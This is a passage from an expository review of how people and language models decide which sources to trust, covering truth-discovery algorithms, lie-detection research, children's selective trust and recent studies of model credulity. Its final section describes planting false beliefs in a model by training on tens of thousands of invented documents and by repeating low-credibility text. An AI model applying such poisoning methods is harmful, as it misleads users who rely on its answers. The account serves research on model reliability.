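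The squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the researchers set the sites' starting reliabilities by checking some of their facts against Freebase, a large public database. This may overstate the benefit, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for scoring. The researchers did not correct for sites that copied from each other, because no method of detecting copying could yet handle billions of pages.

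### When the largest group is wrong

Berti-Equille's main experiment shows what can happen when sources are not independent. In it, 13 AI agents, many of them variants of the same underlying model, answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Six agents used a weak model and were right 43% to 49% of the time, while four used a stronger one and were right 76% to 83% of the time.

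A majority vote, which counts all sources equally, was right 62.4% of the time, while the Dawid-Skene model, which weights sources by their estimated reliability, was right 50.0% of the time. The model gave the six weak agents the highest reliability estimates because they agreed with each other, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of the questions.

Berti-Equille then made agents built on the same model share roughly one vote, which raised accuracy to 71.6%. Grouping agents by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong, worked equally well. In a separate test, Berti-Equille added a large group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answers. A method based on shared errors was then right only about 46% of the time, because the group's answers now appeared to be correct. Grouping by answers alone gave about 72%, and grouping by underlying model gave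 about 86% when the added agents were labelled as sharing a model.

But sources can also agree because they know the answer, in which case an agent who discounts them loses good evidence. In random subsets of the 13 agents on MMLU, sharing votes beat the majority 98% of the time when the largest group was not the most accurate, but did worse 84% of the time when it was. Berti-Equille tested two statistics that might distinguish these cases without known answers, and neither worked reliably.

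Checking sources against a few known answers worked better than any of these methods. An agent who checked 20 questions and then followed the best source was right 80.5% of the time on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for vote sharing. A short track record is weak evidence for choosing between two similar sources, but it can be enough when the sources differ this much.

### Polling a population with a known share of liars

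The agent's position is better if he knows how many sources are bad, even if he doesn't know which ones. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, consider a user who wants to hire a good service provider and asks other users for their opinions. Some of them are liars who always say the opposite of what they think. If there are *N* users, of whom *l* are liars, and he asks *q* of them at random, the probability that most of those he asks are truthful is

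sum over all *i* greater than *q*/2 of [C(*N* − *l*, *i*) × C(*l*, *q* − *i*)] / C(*N*, *q*)

Here *i* is the number of truthful users in the sample, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The user asks the smallest number of people that makes this probability high enough. In a population of 40, 95% confidence requires asking 3 people if there are 4 liars, 9 if there are 10, 25 if there are 16, and 39 if there are 19.

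In simulations with 40 users and a 95% target, the quality of the chosen providers stayed steady until there were about 16 liars and then declined. Sen and Sajja say that at that point the user would need to ask more people than there were, but their formula gives 25 people. The decline may be partly because truthful users sometimes misjudged providers, which made a narrow truthful majority less dependable. Results also got worse when users underestimated the number of liars.

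Knowing the share of liars removes the ambiguity in the Dawid-Skene model. A user who knew that 30 of the 40 people were liars could believe the opposite of what most of them told him. If exactly half were liars, asking more people would not help. The calculation also works only if he picks people at random, so it doesn't protect him if a provider supplies its own list of satisfied customers.

### Going by the numbers among experts

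A novice often doesn't know whether experts who agree have copied one another, like the followers of Goldman's guru, and philosophers disagree about what the novice should then assume. In Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's model, everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess adds some weight. Goldman objects that this would count each of the guru's followers. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent until the novice has reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, so a novice shouldn't presume independence.

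Experts who are only partly independent can together provide strong evidence. Suppose an expert's colleagues, each judging separately, would endorse her claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but six together have a ratio of about 11, slightly higher than the ratio of 9 for one fully independent expert who is right 90% of the time.

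Goldman accepts that scientists who criticise each other's work are probably independent enough for their numbers to count as evidence, and that a novice may be right to side with a nearly unanimous field. He is more doubtful when opinion is divided. He would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

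Counting experts equally also assumes that they are equally reliable. *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* (Liberatore, 2022) argues that an agent who doesn't know which expert is better should instead consider every possible weighting and accept only what holds under all of them. This policy is extremely cautious. If nine doctors disagree with a tenth, some weighting favours the tenth, so the patient can accept neither view.

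A patient who has to act can instead average over how reliable the doctors might be, as a hearer does with a stranger. If nothing distinguishes the doctors, he gives them equal weight on the first question. Over many questions he can come to weight them differently, because he can see which doctors tend to agree and may learn how some of their patients did.

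## How people judge who is credible

A hearer gains from a selective trust policy only if he can tell good sources from bad. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1940s and found that it depends heavily on the evidence people have. People judge sources fairly well when they can compare a source's reports with what turned out to be true, but badly when they have only the speaker's manner to go by. Even a correct judgement of a source can stop influencing what people believe within weeks.

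### Hovland and Weiss and the sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether the same text persuades people more when they trust its supposed author. They gave history students at Yale booklets of four articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its source, which varied from booklet to booklet. The source named for the submarine article was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

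Students learned almost as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 82% and 84% of factual questions correctly. But trusted sources changed their opinions much more. Among the 61 students who attended every session, the net shift towards the article's position (the share of cases in which a student moved towards it, minus the share in which he moved away) was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students also judged the articles partly by their own opinions, as belief-based updating would predict. When a trusted source argued for something they already believed, they called its conclusion justified 72% of the time, compared with 50% when they had disagreed or had no opinion.

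Four weeks later the difference between the sources had disappeared. The net shift had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland had seen a similar delayed rise among soldiers who watched army propaganda films, and had called it the *sleeper effect*. He first suspected that people forget where a claim came from. But the students could still name more than half of the distrusted sources, and trusted them no more than before. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the students had discounted the distrusted articles when they read them, but later no longer thought of the source when the topic came up.

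Later research found a weaker effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. Over time, people who had heard a message from a credible source moved away from it by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. People who had been given a reason to discount the message moved towards it by 0.08, but so did people who had never received a message. On average, then, credible sources lose part of their advantage over time, but distrusted messages don't become more persuasive.

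A true sleeper effect appeared only when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments and learned of the reason for doubt after the message. One explanation is that the arguments and the warning both fade, but the warning fades faster if it comes last. Checking the source before reading should therefore help a reader avoid the effect.

More recent experiments also suggest that source labels work better at first than later. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that put the immediate effect of a credible source on attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims as less credible when the claims were labeled as advertising, but the label made much less difference in a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* finds that warnings on fake news also help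 only briefly. A trust policy can therefore fail even after people judge a source correctly, if they remember the claim but forget how far they decided to believe it.

### Accuracy at detecting lies

The students at Yale knew their sources by reputation. People know much less about a stranger, but many believe they can judge a stranger's honesty by watching for signs of lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment, and usually half of the statements they heard were lies. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

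Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies of lie detection differed mainly in how suspicious the participants were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. Where participants caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between the two success rates across studies was −0.53). Professional experience doesn't seem to help, since police officers and courtroom judges do no better than students.

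People's ability to tell lies from truths is respectable by the standards of social psychology, larger than about 60% of the effects that researchers in the field have measured. But that comparison divides the effect by the differences between judges, so it is a poor measure of how much a single hearer gains. Suppose a hearer thinks a speaker is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth. An impression of honesty favors truth by a likelihood ratio of 1.15 (0.61 / 0.53), and an impression of dishonesty favors a lie by a ratio of 1.2 (0.47 / 0.39). If he uses these ratios correctly, his expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.248.

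The results also bear on Fricker's view that a speaker's manner very often betrays insincerity. Judges who saw a silent video did worse than those who could also hear the speaker or those who only read a transcript. Bond and DePaulo think this is because people picture a liar as someone tormented by guilt, and a silent video gives them little besides this stereotype to judge by. A speaker can look tormented for many reasons, including fear of not being believed. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more dishonest to the judges.

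The stereotype that liars avoid eye contact is nearly universal, according to Levine (2018). In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) asked whether judges fail because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. They compared 66 kinds of behaviour with people's judgements and found, for example, that judges were much more likely to think speakers were lying if they seemed incompetent. They concluded that judges fail mainly because the signs are weak. If so, teaching people better signs will help only a little, because honest and dishonest speakers behave too much alike.

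In these experiments, judges encounter a stranger briefly and cannot check the facts. The results therefore show the limits of judging credibility by manner, but not how well people judge it with other evidence.

### Levine's truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built *truth-default theory* around these findings. It holds that people normally assume others are honest without considering that they might be lying. They begin to consider it when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from a third person, or a claim that conflicts with known facts. If the suspicion becomes strong enough, they look for evidence, and they may settle the matter much later, when a document turns up or the liar confesses.

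*Truth bias* is Levine's term for the tendency to presume that a speaker is honest, whether or not they are. He measures it as the share of messages that people judge to be honest, which has always been above half in his experiments. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, it was about 56%. These laboratory figures probably understate the bias in ordinary life, because asking people to spot lies gives them a reason to be suspicious.

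Levine argues that believing people by default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. Most experiments hide this advantage by using equal numbers of truths and lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with that problem in mind. If nine statements in ten are honest, a hearer who believes every statement is right 90% of the time. If he judges by manner instead, with the success rates found in the laboratory (61% for truths and 47% for lies), he is right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). Only 12% of the statements he takes for lies will be lies, barely more than the 10% he would find by picking statements at random.

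This supports the credulist argument that a bad filter rejects more truths than falsehoods. It doesn't show that hearers should ignore everything they know about a speaker. Levine's theory gives them better reasons for suspicion than shifting eyes, and a hearer who acts only on those reasons is still being selective. The theory is about honesty, so it gives no reason to think an honest stranger is competent.

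### Which informants children trust

Reid observed that children believe nearly everything and learn caution from experience. Experiments suggest that this caution begins early. In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two adults naming familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly, for instance by calling a ball a shoe. The adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified which adult was reliable, or which was unreliable, preferred the reliable adult's new names. The other children showed no preference.

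In a 2007 experiment by Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds chose between two adults who differed in accuracy. The better adult was right either 100% or 75% of the time, and the worse one 25% or 0%. Four-year-olds preferred the better adult in every combination. Three-year-olds did so only if the better adult had made no mistakes. If she was right 75% of the time, they did not reliably prefer her even to an adult who was always wrong. The four-year-olds behaved as if they were comparing how often each adult was right, while the three-year-olds seemed to distrust anyone who had made a single error.

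Children also use cues that have less to do with accuracy, such as familiarity. Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris found that three-, four- and five-year-olds all initially preferred to learn from a teacher they knew over one they didn't. When the familiar teacher then misnamed common objects, three-year-olds mostly went on trusting her, but older children trusted her less, especially the five-year-olds.

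Three-year-olds are especially inclined to believe what people tell them. In experiments by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, an adult misled children about where she had hidden a sticker. If she marked the wrong place with an arrow, the children soon learned to look in the other place. If she told them the wrong place, they kept believing her, even though they found out each time that she had been wrong. They had the same feedback in both cases, so their difficulty was apparently in doubting what someone said.

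In 2020 Yan Tong, Fuxing Wang and Judith Danovitch combined 51 studies of children aged three to six. Children preferred informants who were knowledgeable or had attractive social qualities such as kindness. When the two conflicted, three-year-olds showed no preference for the more knowledgeable informant, while older children consistently chose knowledge over social appeal. By the age of four, then, most children can use an informant's simple track record to decide whom to trust. However, these experiments make the task easy, because the informants name familiar objects such as a ball and the children can tell at once who is wrong.

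### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and six colleagues, including Clément and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, argued in 2010 that children's selectivity is part of a wider human capacity, which they called *epistemic vigilance*. They described it as a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Some assess the source's competence and goodwill towards the hearer. Others assess the content, mainly by checking it against what the hearer already believes.

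Sperber and colleagues start from the evolutionary claim that communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it. Speakers can often gain by misleading others, and if hearers had no defence, they would lose so much that they would do better to stop listening. Since people do listen, they must have some way to limit the harm. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a busy street, where people trust each other not to collide but would notice if someone veered towards them. On this view, people can be vigilant without being generally suspicious. Fricker's idea of monitoring is similar.

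Michaelian replied that hearers are too bad at spotting lies for their vigilance to explain why communication is reliable. He argued that it is reliable mostly because speakers are honest for reasons of their own. Sperber answered that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. A liar who escapes detection at first may still lose his reputation when the facts come out, so hearers can discourage lying even if they can't spot a lie as it is told. This fits Levine's finding that people usually discover lies later. It also means that vigilance depends less on judging the speaker's manner and more on checking the facts and remembering who was wrong.

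### Mercier's case that people are too stubborn

Mercier later argued, most fully in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. He points out that mass persuasion rarely works. Election advertising changes few votes, and Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism mainly in places with a history of it and reduced it in some others. In his view, people mostly accept messages that fit what they already think and reject many they should accept, such as scientific findings about vaccines.

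He also cites experiments on advice, in which people who hear someone else's estimate of a quantity typically move only about a third of the way towards it. To see when this is a mistake, suppose that a person's own estimates have an average squared error of 100 and that his adviser's errors are unrelated to his own. The table shows the error of his final estimate.

| Adviser's squared error | Ignoring the advice | Moving a third of the way | Moving halfway | Best possible weighting |
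|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (much better than he is) | 100 | 47 | 31 | 20 |
| 100 (equally good) | 100 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 (much worse) | 100 | 89 | 125 | 80 |

Someone who moves a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion loses little accuracy if the adviser is his equal, and limits his error if the adviser is poor. He loses a lot if the adviser is an expert. The experiments therefore support Mercier's charge of stubbornness most clearly where people had good evidence that the adviser knew more than they did and still moved no further.

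In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued, contrary to Mercier's view, that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and need further effort to reject it. In his experiments, people who were distracted while learning that a statement was false often remembered it later as true. Mercier replies that many of these statements were about invented or unfamiliar things, such as the meanings of words in a language the participants didn't know, so the participants had no beliefs to check them against. Later experiments found that people can reject a false statement quickly and with little effort when they know something about the subject.

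A harder finding for Mercier is the *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a statement more believable because they have heard it before. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition had this effect even on statements that contradicted what people knew. For example, people were more inclined to accept the statement that a sari is a pleated skirt worn by Scotsmen after seeing it twice, although many of them could name such a skirt. The effect is usually modest, and few people end up convinced of something absurd. But it shows that checking claims against existing beliefs is an unreliable defence, since people often don't use what they know.

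Mercier accepts that many people hold false beliefs, but argues that they seldom act on them when doing so takes much effort or risk. For instance, most people who said they believed that children were captive in a pizzeria did nothing to rescue them. Their inaction is a good reason to doubt that they held the belief firmly. Mercier's argument is less reassuring when a false belief is easy to act on, as when it leads someone to decline a vaccine.

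### Learning whether a source is helpful, random, biased or lying

Much of this dispute is about what people do when they know nothing about a source and have to learn from its record. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested this with 123 American adults, who imagined living on a planet with blue and green policies. In each round, blue and green were equally likely to be the better policy. Participants saw which policy each of five experts at a news station endorsed, stated how confident they were that blue or green was better, and then learned the answer.

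Each participant spent 28 rounds with each of four stations, without knowing what kinds of station there were. At the *helpful* station every expert was right 75% of the time. At the *random* station each was right 50% of the time, and at the *opposite* station 25% of the time. Experts at the *blue-biased* station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. Bayes' rule gives the confidence in blue that someone who knew the station should have:

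| Experts endorsing blue | Helpful | Random | Opposite | Blue-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.01 | 0.50 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | below 0.01 | 0.95 |

The last column is the hardest to learn. Three endorsements out of five are a majority for blue, but a station that favours blue would usually give it more if blue were correct, so they are evidence for green.

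After the 28 rounds, participants saw every possible number of endorsements without learning the answers. On average, they followed the helpful station's advice and reversed the opposite station's. With the opposite station, their accuracy rose from chance in the first seven rounds to almost the level they reached with the helpful station. People can therefore learn to use an anti-reliable source, which did not happen in the simulations with either fixed trust or belief-based updating. Participants could do this because they learned the correct answer after each of the 28 rounds.

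Participants departed from the Bayesian standard in two main ways. First, they began by assuming that stations were helpful, as if each expert were right about 60% of the time, and at the end they still gave the random station's reports some weight. Second, they had trouble with bias. When three of the blue-biased station's experts endorsed blue, participants were on average nearly undecided, although they should have been about 81% confident in green. Even this average depended on a minority, since most people's answers showed no clear sign that they had noticed the bias.

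In a second experiment, 111 people never learned the answer. After each report, they saw the endorsements of an independent council of five experts, each right 75% of the time, and the researchers told them how good the council was. The council's endorsements were still strong evidence, since a majority of such a council is right 90% of the time. An ideal Bayesian learner did almost as well with the council as with the truth, but the participants did noticeably worse. During the first half of the rounds, the opposite station misled them so often that they were right less than half the time, though by the end of the 28 rounds they had mostly learned to ignore it. As a group, they did not detect the blue-biased station's slant. They also relied more on their initial optimism, starting as if each expert were right about 68% of the time.

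Schulz and colleagues found that a Bayesian model matched the participants' answers well, especially in the first experiment. The model had nine adjustable settings, including each person's initial trust and tendency to forget, so the match shows that people learned in a broadly Bayesian way, but not that they learned as well as possible. An ideal learner with no such settings was more accurate than the participants in both experiments. The assumption that strangers are helpful hurt participants here because only one station in four fully justified it, but the researchers point out that it may serve people well in ordinary life.

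Participants rated the opposite station as the least trustworthy, but some said it improved their decisions. Their answers to questions about trust in other people and media use did not predict how well they did in the task. Skill at learning from an unfamiliar station may therefore have little influence on which newspapers people believe, which also depends on loyalties and what they hear from others.

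### Learning from agents known to lie

Participants in that experiment had to work out how good each station was. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) instead told people in advance how often each source lied. Their 204 participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw whether they had won, but were told by one of three computer agents, each with a star rating for truthfulness. The three-star agent always told the truth, the two-star agent did so 75% of the time and the one-star agent 50% of the time. Participants earned a bonus for their real winnings, so they had reason to discount reports from the less truthful agents.

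An ideal learner who knows nothing about a machine expects it to pay out half the time. This estimate should rise to 0.67 if the three-star agent reports a win, and to 0.58 if the two-star agent does. It should stay at 0.50 after a report from the one-star agent, because that agent reports at random. People were more likely to choose a machine again after good news than after bad, and the difference followed the same order, largest for the three-star agent and smallest for the one-star agent.

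The difference for the one-star agent should have been zero, but it was about five percentage points, and following that agent's reports made people's choices worse. This might be partly because participants didn't realize the reports were worthless. The researchers had told them that the agent lied half the time, but not what that implied. The task was also demanding, with three pairs of machines and three agents to follow at once. In an earlier version with 104 people and one pair of machines at a time, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found no sign that people learned from the agent that was right half the time.

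Reports from the agent that never lied also influenced people more than they would have influenced an ideal learner, especially just after a less truthful agent had reported on the same machines. The researchers suggest that a credible report stands out by contrast with doubtful ones. People who learn this way can draw conclusions from too few true reports, since even an honest report of one win is weak evidence of how often a machine pays.

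When one of the lying agents reported a win, people became more inclined to choose the machine again, but its reports of losses had no detectable effect. People may have accepted the news they liked and dismissed the rest as lies. They learned from both kinds of report when the three-star agent gave them, though still more from wins. Vidal-Perez and colleagues had predicted that doubt about the source would strengthen this bias toward wins. In the main experiment, they found this only when they measured the bias as a share of everything people had learned from the agent.

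A reviewer whose comments appear with *Disinformation elicits learning biases* considers this weak evidence. People learn less from less credible agents, so a bias of constant size will be a larger share of what they learn. Some of the apparent bias could also come from a habit of repeating earlier choices regardless of what people are told. The researchers' simulations of this habit produced the same pattern, though it was weaker than in people. The earlier version of the experiment did find a larger bias for less credible agents on both measures, so the question remains open.

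People also gave more weight to reports that were likely to be true, given how often the machine actually paid out. Participants didn't know those rates, but anyone who had begun to suspect that a machine was good could have treated a reported loss as a probable lie. This would be a form of belief-based updating, applied to single reports instead of to the source. An ideal learner does this too, but the effect in people was larger than the Bayesian models predicted.

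Another reviewer objected that these models were simple, and that a more elaborate Bayesian model might explain some of the apparent biases. A model of simpler, non-Bayesian learning fitted 71% of participants better than a Bayesian model that accepted each agent's stated truthfulness. When the researchers let the Bayesian model assume that people misjudged how truthful the lying agents were, the non-Bayesian model fitted only 54% of participants better, which could be chance. Much of the departure from the Bayesian standard could therefore come from people misjudging how truthful known liars were, even though the screen displayed this information.

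## How language models choose which sources to believe

A language model takes in other people's claims at two points. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text better, and the model absorbs many of the claims in that text. Later, it may read documents, search results or messages before answering a question. Researchers usually count a model as believing a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true. A model that is selective about claims at one of these points could still be gullible at the other, so the two need separate experiments.

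### Random tags in training text

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that a model might learn during training which sources to absorb. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people.

1. They replaced people's names with random aliases, so that a question might ask what "xyz" did and the answer would be "queen".
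2. They added definitions saying whom an alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers (xyz is Cleopatra). Definitions with the second tag never did.
3. They trained the model on the questions, answers and definitions as separate items.
4. In a second stage, they trained it on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers about them.
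5. They then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model did better on new aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held over 20 runs with different tags. The tags had no meaning of their own, and nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating them differently, so it must have learned to tell them apart in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model learns how to learn without training designed for that purpose.

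The effect depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the model ignored the tags. When 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were right and only 5% of those with the unreliable tag were, the model learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had also seen the answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. The effect appeared in models with at least a billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in three other families of language model and in an image-recognition network.

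The researchers could not explain one exception to this pattern. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable tag. On that test, the model had clearly learned to discount an unreliable source, but it trusted an unfamiliar source more than one that had always been accurate.

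### How the discount might work

Each training step moves the model's parameters in a direction, called the gradient, that improves its prediction of the current text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that, because of the first stage, a step on a reliably tagged definition improves the model's answers about that alias more than a step on an unreliably tagged one does. In support of this, they found that the gradients for definitions and for the matching questions pointed in more similar directions when the tag was reliable, even for people the model had not yet trained on.

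Training on small batches of text is thought to favour model states where gradients point in similar directions. Consistent with this, the effect shrank as the batches grew and nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model then learned less of everything, so this test is not decisive.

The model probably doesn't absorb both kinds of definition equally and then look up their sources to retrieve only the reliable ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it answered questions, and the classifiers could not tell which tag an alias's definition had carried. If a model discounts a claim while learning it, it could avoid the mistake of Hovland and Weiss's students, who still remembered the claim weeks later but no longer connected it with its source.

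In this experiment, a tag was reliable if its definitions fitted the rest of the training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the effect as an inference in which the model uses a source's reliability to explain how well its statements match the other data. This resembles outcome-based updating when the other text is true. When the other text is false, a source that corrects a common error will look unreliable, as it would if sources were judged by agreement.

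### Labelling training text with its origin

Real training text has no such tags, but developers can add labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents, because models trained only on labelled text do worse without the labels.

The labels can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's full web address needed 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match the average score that a model trained without labels reached after 100 billion. Labels giving a document's educational quality, or its topic and format, brought no such gain. This suggests that addresses don't help mainly by showing the model which documents are good, since the quality labels should then have helped too. *Beyond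 URLs* (2025) finds that the site's name and the rest of the address, which often reveals the topic, each contribute something the other doesn't.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels are worse than models trained without them at working out from a short prompt what kind of text it is. With long enough prompts, they do better. All these gains and losses are in general skill, so they don't show whether a model that has seen the labels believes an encyclopedia over a gossip site.

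In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of credible sources more directly. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 invented documents that all supported a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents so that the claim came from well-known, credible people and institutions, from fictional ones, or from nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

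It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Plausibility mattered too, since the probability the model gave a false claim beforehand explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly it came to believe different false claims. A model in training therefore does something like judging claims by their plausibility, and here it did so regardless of who made them.

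These results are compatible with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose tags predicted accuracy perfectly over thousands of questions. Slocum and colleagues' documents never contradicted one another, so they gave the model no reason to prefer some sources over others. What the model already knew about famous institutions may have had little effect when 40,000 documents agreed.

Models believe a claim less firmly when they read it in a prompt than when they are trained on it. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in a model's instructions instead of its training, the model used the claim in practical tasks but often dropped it when asked to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as if learned in training. This came close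 to training on each fact separately on some tests but fell short on others.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found that every model they tested could rank sources sensibly when asked, but did not consistently act on the ranking. In one task, a model read a single untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction that mentioned a government agency's budget, and was then asked about the budget. The instructions told it to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say so if it didn't know. Every model repeated the document's figure more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one, and models that reasoned at length before answering did best.

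In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how the type of source affects which of two conflicting claims a language model chooses. They gave 13 openly available models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how likely each model was to choose each version, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how those probabilities changed. Because the facts and sources were invented, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of either.

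All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

This ranking reversed when the less trusted source's text was repeated. If a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model favoured the user's version, and the average shift was 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. Naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than adding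 another person behind it.

A second copy from the same user has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the model's belief. Whether two independent users outweigh an agency depends on how reliable each source is. If each user is right 70% of the time and the agency 90%, the odds are 9 to 5.4 in favour of the agency. If each user is right 80% of the time instead, the odds are 16 to 9 in favour of the users. Whether the two users share one table or have one each should make no difference.

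Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues gave one small model extra training and an instruction to consider the sources. This removed up to 79% of the repetition effect and kept at least 72% of the original preferences.

The models rarely indicated that the evidence was inconclusive. The tables gave no basis for deciding which version was right, but when the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13%. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) found something similar using real documents on contentious questions. About half of the claims in three models' answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and asking the models for balance barely changed this.

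### Impossible statistics

A source's type is at best a rough guide to its reliability, and the content of its report can be a better one. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models check that content. In more than a million trials, six models read a workplace chat in which a senior figure, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party gave conflicting estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Each model then gave its own estimate.

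The researchers varied how the analyst presented the estimate. It could be a bare number or come with a sound method, with or without statistics. Some versions described a method unsuited to the question. In others the method was sound but the statistics were impossible. They also varied how many of the others sided with the analyst, whether sources disclosed a personal interest, and whether the senior figure spoke as a boss or a colleague. The results below average over the last two. The measure of influence is

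(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and a score of 1 means that it followed the analyst.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a number alone had little influence, and so did an unsuitable method. A sound method had a lot of influence, and adding statistics increased it further. But impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In one example, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and put the figure between 48.97% and 49.03%, a margin of 0.03 points either way. The margin for a sample of that size is about two points.

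When the models saw only the analyst's message and were asked to review its statistics, they identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time. A flaw in the marketing example was harder, and none of them found it more than 23% of the time, so they may have lacked the knowledge to spot it. In the chat, the three Claude models questioned the impossible range in only 15% to 29% of cases, and when they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. One wrote that something seemed off about the range, then moved more than four-fifths of the way from the others' figure of about 82% to the analyst's 49%.

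Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
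| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

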